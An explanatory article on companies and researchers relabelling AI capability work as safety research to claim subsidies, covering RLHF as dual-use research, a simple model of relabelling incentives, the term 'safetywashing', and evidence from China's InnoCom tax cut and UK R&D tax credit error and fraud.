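# Relabelling of capability research as AI safety research under subsidies

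## What it means to subsidise safety research by category

Governments, foundations and AI companies sometimes set aside money for AI safety research. They usually subsidise it by category, which means they write a qualifying definition that describes the work they will pay for and fund whatever matches. Relabelling means reporting work under a subsidised category without changing the work in substance. In AI, the concern is that researchers and companies will describe work that makes systems more capable as work that makes them safer, and collect money for things they would have done anyway.

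One project from early 2022 could have been classed as either safety or capability research. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced that a new family of models, InstructGPT, would be the default on its API, the service through which other firms' software uses its language models. The older model, GPT-3, had been trained to predict the next word of internet text, and users often had to word their prompts carefully to get what they wanted. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) describes how the company adjusted GPT-3 using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hired labellers wrote good answers to customers' prompts and ranked several of the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 until its outputs scored well with the second model. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*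 (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

OpenAI presented this as alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend, and said it was the first time it had applied such research to its product. It had grounds for the label, since the new models made up facts less often and produced slightly less toxic text. But the project could equally have been classed as product development, because it gave customers a more useful model. OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, and warned that a model that follows instructions may also be easier to misuse.

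OpenAI does not mention a subsidy in its account. If a government had offered a tax credit for alignment research at the time, the company would have had to choose a heading for the salaries and computing costs. One heading would have earned the credit, though the engineers would have done the same work under either.

### Safety, capability and dual-use research

Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. A fairly clear example is research on anomaly detectors, which warn the operator when a model receives an input unlike its training data or begins to behave strangely, so that a person can step in. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) reports that more accurate image classifiers also tended to be better at detecting anomalies, but that researchers could improve detection without much gain in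 accuracy.

Capability research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, classifies its own projects in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It counts as capability research any work that makes large language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning algorithms.

Dual-use research here means research that advances both safety and capability, so that either label is partly true (the term usually refers to research with both civilian and military applications). RLHF is the standard example. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that tuning a model to satisfy its users makes toxic language less likely, but also improves the model's ability to reason, plan and write code, because users prefer a cleverer assistant. Capability work can also advance safety. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is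 capability work by any account, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it also makes models more robust.

People in the field disagree about how to classify such work. Anthropic reports that the AI safety community often debates whether RLHF "really" was safety research. Anthropic argues that it was, mainly because later safety techniques grew out of RLHF, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles with less human feedback. The company also says that developers may invest more in safety if safety work makes their models more valuable. Anthropic sells models trained with RLHF, so its view warrants some caution, but this commercial interest does not refute its arguments.

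Hendrycks and Mazeika would apply a stricter test. They ask researchers to measure how a method affects both a safety metric and general capabilities, and to claim a contribution to safety only if the balance between the two improves. They argue that capability gains have mixed effects on safety, so a gain in capability is not evidence of a gain in safety, though they do not consider capability gains bad in themselves.

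The choice of test matters a good deal once money depends on it. The definition above depends on the research's purpose, which a tax inspector cannot observe and a researcher with mixed motives may not be sure of. A test based on results is harder to pass with a persuasive description, but results arrive after the funder has approved the project, and often after it has paid.

### Who applies the label and who checks it

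In a competitive grant programme, the funder publishes a call, applicants describe their projects, and reviewers choose among them. Applicants label their own work as safety research in the proposal. The reviewers, who are often specialists, check that label before any money is paid, but they can only check the plan, and the researcher may later do something different. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argue that grants give researchers a reason to frame their work in terms of safety even when the advances are mostly in capabilities. They offer this to explain what they see in their field, and did not count applications.

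A company claiming a tax credit labels its own research, generally after doing it, when it fills in its tax return. If the credit is 20 per cent, a company that reports $10 million of qualifying research subtracts $2 million from its tax bill. The tax authority typically examines only some of the claims, and its inspectors are likely to know more about payroll records than about machine learning. No panel compares projects, so whether research qualifies depends almost entirely on how the rules define safety research. A company that makes no profit has no tax bill to reduce, so it gets nothing from the credit that year unless the rules allow a cash payment, though it may be able to carry the credit forward.

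The third form is a pledge, in which a company promises a fixed share of its staff, budget or computing power to safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends that at least 30 per cent of a laboratory's research scientists work on reducing risks. The company applies the safety label itself and, unless it lets an outsider look, also checks it. Outsiders may pay nothing, in which case the company's reward is its reputation or a regulator's goodwill. Inside the company, a pledge still works much like a subsidy, because teams that count as safety teams have a claim on the protected staff or computing time. A company with 1,000 research scientists, 100 of whom work on safety, can reach 30 per cent by hiring 286 more safety researchers or by moving 200 of its other scientists to safety work. It can also call those 200 safety researchers without changing their work, which costs almost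 nothing.

### Four ways to respond to a subsidy

Discussions of abuse tend to conflate several kinds of behaviour that need different remedies. Suppose the InstructGPT team worked for a company that could claim a credit for "research that aligns AI systems with human intent".

The company might report 40 engineers on the project when 25 worked on it. This is false reporting. An auditor can check the claim against the payroll, and fraud law already covers it.

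Or the company might report its true count of 25 engineers and describe their unchanged work as alignment with human intent. This is relabelling, and every sentence of the claim may be true. An auditor who suspects something is wrong cannot point to a false figure and has to argue about what the definition means. With dual-use research the auditor may well lose, because the label partly fits. The funder's complaint is that it paid for a change that did not happen.

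A company might also alter the project slightly to qualify. If the definition requires "a measured safety outcome", the team can run a test for toxic language at the end of each training run and otherwise carry on as before. Such changes are sometimes useful, since the test may catch a fault that the team would have missed. But the company claims the credit on the cost of the whole project, while the test is in effect all that the funder gets in return.

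Finally, the company might take ten engineers off instruction-following and set them to work on detecting dangerous behaviour hidden inside models. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives such detection as an example of research that can greatly improve safety without adding to general capabilities. The funder wants only this change of direction. Economists who study subsidies call additional work of the intended kind the real response. Small changes differ from real ones in degree, so a funder that wants to police the boundary has to decide how much change is enough.

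### Additionality

Additionality is the extent to which subsidised work would not have happened without the subsidy. It would be a problem for funders even if every applicant were honest. For example, a laboratory that has studied anomaly detection for years, and has always called it safety research, can claim a new credit for that work, and the government then pays for research the laboratory was already doing.

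It helps to split the spending that a company reports into parts. Leaving aside false reporting:

reported spending = safety work that would have happened anyway + real response + relabelled work

Suppose a company spent $10 million a year on safety research before the government introduced a 20 per cent credit. Afterwards it spends $3 million more on safety research and relabels $12 million of unchanged instruction-following work as safety research. It reports $25 million and receives $5 million, of which $2 million goes to the old safety research, $0.6 million to the new, and $2.4 million to the relabelled work.

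The government gets nothing extra for subsidising either the old safety research, which would have happened anyway, or the relabelled work. Had the company relabelled nothing, it would have reported $13 million, and an official comparing that with the earlier $10 million would have seen the true increase of $3 million. With relabelling, the official sees an increase of $15 million in return for a $5 million credit, or three dollars of new safety research for every dollar of public money. The true figure is 60 cents. Both kinds of work make the subsidy expensive, but relabelling also makes it look successful, so a government that trusts the figures may enlarge it.

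The remedies differ as well. Under a baseline rule, a government pays only for spending above an earlier level. With a baseline of $10 million, the company would lose the $2 million for its old research but keep the $2.4 million for the relabelled work, because relabelled work looks the same as an increase in safety spending. A stricter definition of safety research might exclude the instruction-following project, but it would not change the payment for the old research. In practice, officials see only the total. Outsiders have to estimate what the company would have done without the credit, because nobody observes it.

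Additional spending may still fail to bring additional safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that safety research should improve safety "more than it would have been improved by default", and by default they mean through the ordinary progress of AI, with or without a subsidy. If a fault in today's models will disappear as developers build larger ones, a grant to repair it can pay for research that would not otherwise have happened and still leave future systems no safer. Ren and colleagues use the term "differential safety progress" for technical improvements that raise the safety of AI systems disproportionately to their other properties. A funder that cares about outcomes needs a subsidy to add both effort and safety, and accounting records are evidence only of added effort.

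### The word "safetywashing"

Safetywashing is presenting capability gains, or work with no particular safety benefit, as progress on safety. It overlaps with relabelling, but a company can safetywash in an advertisement when no subsidy is involved, or relabel research on a tax return that the public never reads.

The word entered wider use through two forum posts. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a post of 1 July on the discussion site LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, the practice of misleadingly presenting a company or product as good for the environment. He opened with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which he said spent little on the preserve and many millions on advertising it. He expected the same in AI alignment as the field attracted more resources, since people would gain more by making their projects look friendly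 to alignment. He cited an early instance, a company that planned to train models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl acknowledged that he knew the company only from its website and that the claim about Chevron might be misleading.

Scholl may not have been the first to use the word "safetywashing", though the evidence for earlier use is one person's memory. A commenter under his *Safetywashing* recalled hearing the word often in 2018 while working on AI ethics. Scholl replied that he had searched before writing and had not found much. The commenter thought most of those conversations had been on Twitter and perhaps Slack.

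Vaintrob drafted *Beware safety-washing* (2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 January, before noticing the first post. Vaintrob's definition is broader and covers misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company gives safety a high priority. One tactic the post lists is to concentrate on whichever approach to safety is most convenient. The post also returns to the hotel notices that ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, which save the hotel laundry costs. Scholl had used the same notices to make a different point, guessing that their net effect on the environment was mildly positive and that some of the people who put them up sincerely cared. The towel notice resembles the small change made to fit a definition, in that the benefit is real but much smaller than the credit claimed for it.

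Researchers later narrowed the word "safetywashing" to technical work. Ren and colleagues apply it to techniques that pass for safety research but improve safety no more than they improve a system's other properties. They also tested how much safety benchmarks allow this confusion.

A commenter on Vaintrob's *Beware safety washing* pointed out a weakness in the comparison with greenwashing. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to show objectively that a company is doing the wrong thing. The commenter feared that people would use the term "safety washing" to attack anyone who disagreed with them about safety, such as researchers who work on bias in present-day systems because they find the arguments for existential risk weak. Vaintrob called this a good point, but doubted that the right approach to the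 climate or to humane farming is as well understood as the commenter implied. An official ruling on a claim for a safety subsidy faces the same difficulty and must still reach a decision.

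## When relabelling pays and what it costs

A company that can claim a tax credit for safety research has to decide how much of its other work to include in the claim. A small model with invented numbers illustrates what that decision depends on.

### A model of the decision

Suppose a company spends S on safety research and C on capability research. The government offers a linear credit, which pays a fixed share s of every dollar the company reports as safety research. If the company relabels r dollars of its capability spending as safety research, it collects an extra s × r.

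Relabelling also has costs. Staff have to write descriptions and keep records, and the tax authority may reject the claim or impose a penalty. Let these costs come to

r² / (2kC)

The formula uses a square because a sensible company would start with projects that nearly qualify, such as instruction-following research, and each further project would be harder to defend. C is in the denominator because a company with more capability research has more borderline projects to choose from. The constant k is the fraction of capability spending at which relabelling one more dollar would cost a full dollar, so a looser qualifying definition means a higher k.

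The company's net gain is s × r − r² / (2kC). One more relabelled dollar brings in s and costs r / (kC), so the company goes on relabelling until the two are equal, which happens at

r = s × k × C

In this result, relabelling grows with the pool of capability spending and does not depend on S, the amount of true safety work. If the government doubles the credit rate s, the company relabels twice as much and earns twice as much on each relabelled dollar, so the government pays four times as much for relabelled work. A generous credit may also attract worse claimants. A column on the economics site VoxEU about a Chinese tax break for research reports simulations in which larger tax cuts drew in firms with poorer research opportunities, which had more reason to relabel.

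### A worked example

If the company spends $10 billion on capability research and $100 million on safety research, with a credit of 25 per cent and k at 0.04, it relabels 0.25 × 0.04 × $10 billion, or $100 million. That is 1 per cent of its capability spending but equals its original safety budget.

Assume also that the credit raises true safety spending to $125 million, a real response of $25 million. The table compares this case with one in which the company relabels nothing and one in which it relabels 0.1 per cent of its capability spending.

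| | No relabelling | 0.1% of C | 1% of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True safety spending | $125m | $125m | $125m |
| Relabelled spending | $0 | $10m | $100m |
| Reported spending | $125m | $135m | $225m |
| Relabelled share of reported spending | 0% | 7% | 44% |
| Credit paid | $31.25m | $33.75m | $56.25m |
| Cost per additional dollar of safety work | $1.25 | $1.35 | $2.25 |

Because of the old safety work, the price is already $1.25 without relabelling. Relabelling 1 per cent of capability research adds another dollar, while relabelling 0.1 per cent, which corresponds to a k of 0.004, adds ten cents. Relabelling is a serious problem at the higher rate and a nuisance at the lower one, but an outsider would have trouble telling which rate applies to a company.

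The result also depends on relabelling getting easier as capability spending grows. If it got easier only as the true safety budget grew, with S in place of C in the cost formula, the same company would relabel just $1 million. An inspector who compared each claim with the size of the company's known safety team might have roughly this effect.

### What relabelling costs

The most obvious harm is wasted money. In the example with $100 million of relabelling, the government pays $25 million for work that the credit did not change. The company uses up $12.5 million in paperwork and risk and keeps the other $12.5 million as profit. The split is always even when the cost of relabelling rises with the square of the amount relabelled. A government may dislike the profit, but it is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders and destroys nothing, while the hours that lawyers and engineers spend on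 the paperwork are a loss to everyone.

The credit also makes capability work cheaper, which is a second harm. The company's profit from relabelling is s²kC / 2, so each dollar of capability spending carries an effective subsidy of s²k / 2, or 0.125 per cent with the numbers above. A company deciding whether to train a larger model would hardly notice this discount, but it applies to a very large budget. If capability spending rose by the same percentage as its cost fell, the company would add $12.5 million of capability research, half as much as the $25 million of new safety research.

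The effective subsidy would be much larger if a project could not happen without the money. Suppose a university group has no other funding for a $2 million project that mainly improves performance, and it wins a safety grant for the full amount. The grant then pays for an entire capability project that would not otherwise exist. A tax credit could approach this only if the definition of safety research were so loose that relabelling cost nothing. The company would then relabel all its capability research and receive the full 25 per cent on it.

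Cheaper capability work may or may not make the world less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. In the model, using 1 per cent more computing power for safety raises safety by α per cent, while using 1 per cent more for performance lowers it by θβ per cent. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power reduces safety when θβ is larger than α and increases it when α is larger.

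Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidies to a single developer. A small subsidy could reduce safety, while a large enough one made disaster arbitrarily unlikely because it put the developer far enough ahead to be careful. Subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often made things worse. This matters for a loosely written safety credit because the part that companies earn by relabelling is in effect a general subsidy, and most of it goes to the companies with the largest capability budgets.

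UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn whose results are also mixed. In their model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms join the race. When there are few firms, though, extra resources may improve safety, because the firms have enough to pursue both. These results are theoretical, and neither model includes relabelling.

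The third harm is that relabelling distorts the measure of how much safety research is being done. This makes the subsidy look more successful than it is and comparisons between companies misleading. For example, a second company might spend $1 billion on capability research and $150 million on safety, and also raise its safety spending by a quarter. It has less capability research to relabel, so it relabels only $10 million and reports $197.5 million. The first company reports $225 million and appears to spend more on safety research, although it actually spends $125 million and the second company spends $187.5 million.

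This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. The closest to relabelling is named after a story from colonial India, where British officials supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. In such cases, a regulator gives people a reason to raise a measure, and they do so by changing something the regulator had ignored because it had never varied. With a safety credit, the ignored factor is how a company classifies its projects. Before the credit, a company had little to gain on its tax return from counting more projects as safety research, so its internal figures may have been a fair guide to how much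 safety research it did.

Grant panels face a milder version of the problem even when applicants are honest. A panel choosing the proposals that look most relevant to safety will tend to pick ones that look more relevant than they are. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and point out that nobody can avoid it while using an imperfect measure.

### Projects redesigned to fit a category

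In the model, a company changes only its description of the work. Tax economists have studied what happens when people also change the thing being taxed. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) gives several examples. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches at the back for up to eight passengers. After Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, buyers could soon get a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered rear seats. American manufacturers avoided a tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or longer by making them 17.9 inches long.

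In the theory, each product is a bundle of characteristics, and the government charges a higher tax rate on products that exceed a threshold on one of them. A buyer whose preferred product is just above the threshold gives up almost nothing by choosing one exactly at it, and pays the lower rate on the whole price. Buyers therefore cluster at the threshold, and products just above it disappear. New products may also appear that nobody would have wanted without the tax.

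Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, calls such a line a characteristic notch. In a quantity notch, by contrast, the tax bill jumps when an amount such as income passes a threshold. He observes that tax authorities usually apply several tests to decide which side of a line a case falls on, but the ruling is nearly always either-or. A linear credit for safety research has no quantity notch, since it pays the same share of every qualifying dollar. It would still have a characteristic notch if each project qualified either in full or not at all. With a 25 per cent credit, a team that could bring a $20 million project within the definition by adding a $50,000 safety test would gain a credit of about $5 million.

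Kleven and Slemrod (2009), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation and tax-driven product innovation*, argue that the more alike two goods are, the smaller the difference in their tax rates should be, because buyers can switch between them more easily. In a later version of this work, Gillitzer and colleagues (2017) add that, other things being equal, a government should draw its line where few people would switch sides. By analogy, a large credit that covers RLHF for safety but not RLHF for product quality would encourage relabelling, since the same engineers might do either with the same tools. A line between anomaly detection and pretraining would be harder to cross. The formal results concern taxes on consumer goods. Gillitzer and colleagues argue that the basic insights apply whatever the reason for treating goods differently, including pollution, but they do not discuss research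 subsidies.

### Rewarding one task among several

A credit can also distort the work of a company that reports it honestly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who divides effort among several tasks while the employer can measure the results only imperfectly. If the employee cares only about the total effort, a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. Rewarding any one task therefore becomes harder to justify as performance in the competing tasks becomes harder to measure, and the best contract may be a fixed wage.

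Their main example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

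A tax inspector can count the money a company spends under the heading of safety, but cannot easily measure whether its researchers chose an important problem or abandoned an approach that was failing. Subsidizing that spending encourages the company to focus on what the inspector can count. Relabelling is an extreme case, in which the company puts all the extra effort into its subsidy claim. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this, mentioning the manipulation of accounting figures as an activity that can affect a performance measure without being what the employer wanted.

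The comparison with an employee is imperfect because a teacher has a limited number of hours, while a company can use the credit to hire more people. It can therefore expand measured safety work without neglecting the unmeasured kind. The danger of neglect is greater where experienced safety researchers are scarce and the same few people would have to do both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, so that a strong reward for the first kind does not draw effort away from the second. A funder could similarly support institutes that do only safety research, since in the model above an organisation with no capability research has nothing to relabel. But the funder would then give up its influence over researchers inside the companies that build the largest models.

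### The case for tolerating some relabelling

A government that tried to eliminate relabelling might lose more than it saved. Suppose a tighter definition cut relabelling by the company in the example to $10 million, but also excluded some real safety research or discouraged staff from proposing it. If the real response fell from $25 million to $12.5 million, the credit would cost $30.6 million instead of $56.25 million. Each additional dollar of safety work would then cost $2.45, compared with $2.25 under the looser rule. The stricter definition gives better value only if the real response stays above $13.75 million.

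Research on category boundaries has moved in the same direction. Kleven and Slemrod concluded in 2009 that the best tax system with a limited number of rates would draw its lines so that nobody created products merely to avoid tax. The 2017 version is less strict. It concludes that under certain conditions the government should accept some distortion in the range of products, because a line also lets it set different rates where they do some good.

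Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of the research spending firms reported, but judge that modest benefits to other firms would be enough to justify the tax cuts. Safety research may bring large benefits to outsiders, since a company that prevents a serious accident protects many people who are not its customers. If society valued an additional dollar of safety research at $5, even the leaky credit in the example would be worth having, provided the research it funded actually improved safety.

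A prestigious label may also draw people into the field. A researcher who first describes her work as safety research to win a grant may then attend safety workshops, read the literature and take on students who chose her group because of the label. If a tenth of the $100 million in relabelled work became real safety research this way, the cost per additional dollar would fall from $2.25 to about $1.61. The one-tenth is a guess, and the label could also drive people away, since students who find that work labelled as safety research is ordinary product development may stop trusting the label.

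## Research tax incentives: ordinary costs reported as research

Tax relief for business research is much older than any subsidy for AI safety, and economists have suspected for decades that companies claim some of it by reporting ordinary costs as research. Chen and colleagues trace the concern to studies by Eisner, Albert and Sullivan in 1984 and by Mansfield and Switzer in 1985. They also cite a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office as a sign that policymakers share the concern.

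Relabelled spending and new research look the same in a company's reported total, so investigators need a second source of information. Economists studying China found one elsewhere in the companies' accounts. In the United Kingdom, tax inspectors audit a random sample of claims.

### China's tax cut for high-tech firms

China's InnoCom programme cuts corporate income tax to 15 per cent for firms that the government certifies as high-tech. Before 2008, domestic firms without the certificate paid 33 per cent, while foreign-owned firms paid between 15 and 24 per cent. A 2008 reform set the rate at 25 per cent for both.

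To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its sales on research. Before 2008 the minimum was 5 per cent for every firm. Since then it has been 3 per cent for large firms (annual sales above 200 million yuan, or about $30 million), 4 per cent for medium firms (50 million to 200 million yuan) and 6 per cent for small firms.

Each threshold is a notch, because the lower rate applies to all of a firm's profit as soon as it qualifies. Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million, and spends 2.9 per cent of its sales on research. If it spends another 300,000 yuan on research, it reaches 3 per cent and its tax bill falls from 7.5 million yuan to about 4.5 million, a saving of roughly ten times what it spent. It can save just as much tax by reporting 300,000 yuan of office costs as research.

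The programme also requires that high-tech products make up 60 per cent of sales, that 30 per cent of the workforce have a college degree, and that 10 per cent work in research. Chen and colleagues think the definition of a high-tech product is easy to influence and the make-up of a workforce is hard for tax officials to verify. A firm must also apply in advance and undergo a special audit. Local offices of the science ministry used to issue the certificates, but since the reform the national science ministry, the finance ministry and the tax bureau have issued them jointly.

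### Firms at the thresholds

Chen and colleagues obtained tax records for 2008 to 2011 covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year, about 8 per cent of which reported any research. They sorted the firms by research spending as a share of sales and found that unusually many were at 3, 4 and 6 per cent in 2011. Large firms clustered only at 3 per cent, medium firms only at 4 and small firms only at 6. In survey data for 2006 and 2007, firms clustered only at 5 per cent, the old threshold.

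Large foreign-owned firms already paid low tax rates before 2008, so they had little reason to seek a certificate, and their research spending did not cluster at any level. After the reform removed their special rates, their spending clustered at 3 per cent. It is hard to think of an ordinary business reason for research budgets to follow the tax rules this closely.

To estimate how much reported research rose, Chen and colleagues counted the firms in narrow bands of research spending. They fitted a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold, then used it to estimate how many firms would have been in each band near the threshold without the tax cut. They estimated that the programme raised reported research in 2011 by 25 per cent among large firms, 17 per cent among medium firms and 10 per cent among small ones. These are averages for firms near enough to a threshold to respond,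 not for Chinese industry as a whole. The figure for medium firms is the least certain, with a standard error of almost 10 percentage points.

In 2011, about half the large firms within reach of the threshold and about four-fifths of the small ones stayed below it, though they could have gained by crossing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the other conditions and to the cost of certification, which they estimate at 4.4 per cent of expected profit for the firms that qualified. Firms that crossed the threshold tended to stay above it. Of those above it in 2011, 76 per cent had also been there in 2010.

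### How the relabelled costs came to light

Chinese accounting rules count research as an administrative expense, along with office salaries, business travel and equipment, but tax records list research separately. If a firm hires another engineer, its research spending rises and its other administrative expenses don't change. If it instead reports an office manager's salary as research, its reported research spending rises and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount.

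Chen and colleagues therefore examined other administrative expenses at the thresholds and found a sudden drop in each group. The drop was 0.8 per cent of sales for large firms, 1.3 per cent for medium firms and 1.4 per cent for small ones. For a large firm, that is about a quarter of the research spending it needs to qualify.

The researchers also looked for other explanations. Firms showed no drop at thresholds that did not apply to their size group. Large firms, for example, had none at 4 or 6 per cent. Costs outside the administrative heading did not change. The records contain no sign that firms understated their sales to reach a threshold, or overstated them to qualify for the lower threshold set for larger firms. Inventing costs would have been difficult because the tax administration keeps the invoices that firms exchange with their suppliers for value-added tax. Tax officials and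 company executives told the researchers that misclassifying expenses was the most likely form of manipulation.

The drop is still not an exact measure of relabelling. Firms choose whether to seek the certificate, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their office costs. A firm might cut its administration to pay for real research, or keep better accounts because of the audit and find research costs it had missed. Chen and colleagues repeated their later calculations assuming that a quarter of the drop had causes other than relabelling. The estimated cost of relabelling rose slightly and their other results hardly changed.

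### What the 24.2 per cent figure measures

To estimate how much of the reported research was real, Chen and colleagues built a model of a firm that can reach the threshold by doing more research, relabelling other costs, or both. Firms in the model differ in their productivity and in what it costs them to expand research and to become certified. As in the simpler model of relabelling above, exaggerating costs a firm little at first and much more as the exaggeration grows. The researchers adjusted the model until 30,000 simulated firms reproduced the main patterns in the tax records, including the drop in administrative expenses. They used data only on large firms, which account for more than 80 per cent of research spending.

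The fitted model produced the estimate mentioned earlier, that relabelling accounts for 24.2 per cent of reported research. This is an average for the firms that the programme induced to cross the threshold. A firm that stays below it gains nothing by relabelling, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of all Chinese business research was fictitious. The relabelled share varied widely, from 4.3 per cent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 per cent for one at the ninetieth. Firms with few good research opportunities relabelled most, because real research would have cost them more.

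The figure is a share of everything these firms reported as research, not of the increase. Earlier wording may have caused confusion. The working paper *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018; revised October 2020) describes "one-fourth of the reported R&D increase" as relabelling in its introduction, but also gives 24.2 per cent as a share of reported research. The article published in 2021 gives only the share of reported research.

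The two statements are very different. If a large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan reports exactly 3 per cent of sales, or 30 million yuan, as research, and 24.2 per cent of that is relabelled, its real research is 22.7 million yuan. The median firm in the model raised its real research by 16.4 per cent, so this firm would have spent about 19.5 million without the tax cut. Its reported research has therefore risen by 10.5 million yuan, of which 7.3 million, or about 70 per cent, is relabelling. The example is only a rough guide because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that relabelling made up much more than a quarter of the increase.

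In an earlier summary of the project under the same title, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) reported that the programme had raised research spending by 18.8 per cent in 2009 and reduced other administrative expenses by 8.3 per cent. They concluded that relabelling accounted for 45 per cent of the rise in research as a share of sales. The later figure of 24.2 per cent is not a share of that rise and was calculated by a different method, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

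### Thresholds compared with linear credits

Economists usually advise against notches, which give a very large incentive to a firm just below the threshold and none to a firm far from it. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare InnoCom with a tax credit like the American one, which pays 20 per cent of research spending above a base amount. They calculated the ratio of tax revenue lost under each policy to the real research it brings about, so a lower ratio is better.

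The credit performs much better than InnoCom if relabelling costs firms as much as it does under InnoCom. No firm then relabels, and the credit's ratio is 0.15, compared with 2.5 for InnoCom. InnoCom is expensive because it reduces the tax on all of a firm's profit in return for a modest amount of additional research.

But relabelling would probably be easier under a credit. InnoCom's officials examine only the firms that apply for a certificate, whereas any firm that does research could claim a credit, and the same number of inspectors would have to cover them all. Chen and colleagues lowered the cost of relabelling in the model until firms relabelled 24 per cent of their reported research, as they did under InnoCom. The credit's ratio rose to 4.13, which is worse than InnoCom's. The two policies cost the same when firms relabel 13.85 per cent of their reported research.

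An example shows why the credit deteriorates so quickly. Suppose a company would spend $100 million on research without a credit and $101 million with one, and its base amount is $100 million. The credit is worth 15 cents after tax for each dollar above the base, so an honest claim costs the government $150,000 for $1 million of new research. If 24 per cent of what the company reports is relabelled, it reports $132.9 million and collects the credit on $32.9 million. This costs the government $4.9 million for the same $1 million of new research.

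The result depends heavily on how much relabelling would cost firms under a credit. Chen and colleagues had to assume this because they had no data on Chinese firms claiming such a credit. InnoCom's advantage also seems to come as much from requiring firms to apply in advance and auditing them as from the threshold, and a government could attach similar checks to a linear credit. Chen and colleagues accept that a credit would be better value if officials could make relabelling expensive enough, but point out that detecting it would also cost public money.

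A badly designed notch can encourage relabelling. In the simulations, with the threshold at 6 per cent of sales, lowering the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points, partly because larger tax cuts draw in weaker firms. Combining the 6 per cent threshold with a smaller tax cut, at a rate of 17 per cent, produced about as much additional research as the existing 3 per cent threshold with a rate of 15 per cent, and lost less revenue.

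### Error and fraud in the United Kingdom

Britain gives companies tax relief on the research spending they claim, without a threshold like China's. According to the UK government's *Research and Development Tax Credits Statistics* (2025), companies claimed £7.6 billion of relief on £46.1 billion of research for 2023–24. Britain then had two main schemes, one for small and medium-sized companies and another, the R&D Expenditure Credit, used mainly by larger ones. A merged credit replaced most of this system for accounting periods from April 2024, and small companies that do a great deal of research have a separate scheme.

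A tax authority that audits only suspicious claims learns little about the others. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, therefore introduced the Mandatory Random Enquiry Programme, in which it audits a random sample of claims and uses the results to estimate the rate of error and fraud among all claims. The estimates appear late because companies must first file their claims and inspectors must then finish their audits.

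The first results, in July 2023, raised HMRC's estimate of error and fraud in 2020–21 from £336 million to £1.13 billion, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023). *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits*, from the economics blog haskelecon (2026), puts the new estimate at 16.7 per cent of the relief and adds that about half of all claims broke the rules in some way. Many of the faulty claims must therefore have been only partly wrong.

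The rate peaked at 17.6 per cent in 2021–22 and fell to 9.9 per cent a year later, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). The most recent figures are in HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

| Year | Estimated error and fraud | Share of relief | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £1.13bn | 16.7% | Chartered Institute of Taxation; haskelecon |
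| 2021–22 | £1.34bn | 17.6% | Bloomberg Tax |
| 2022–23 | £759m | 9.9% | Bloomberg Tax |
| 2023–24 | £493m | 6.4% | HMRC |
| 2024–25 | £442m (illustrative) | 5.3% | HMRC |
| 2025–26 | £475m (illustrative) | 5.3% | HMRC |

HMRC describes the figures for the last two years as illustrative and will produce formal estimates once it has enough audit results. It has revised its figures before, lowering its estimate for 2022–23 from 13.3 per cent (£1.1 billion), as quoted in the magazine Tax Adviser, to 9.9 per cent.

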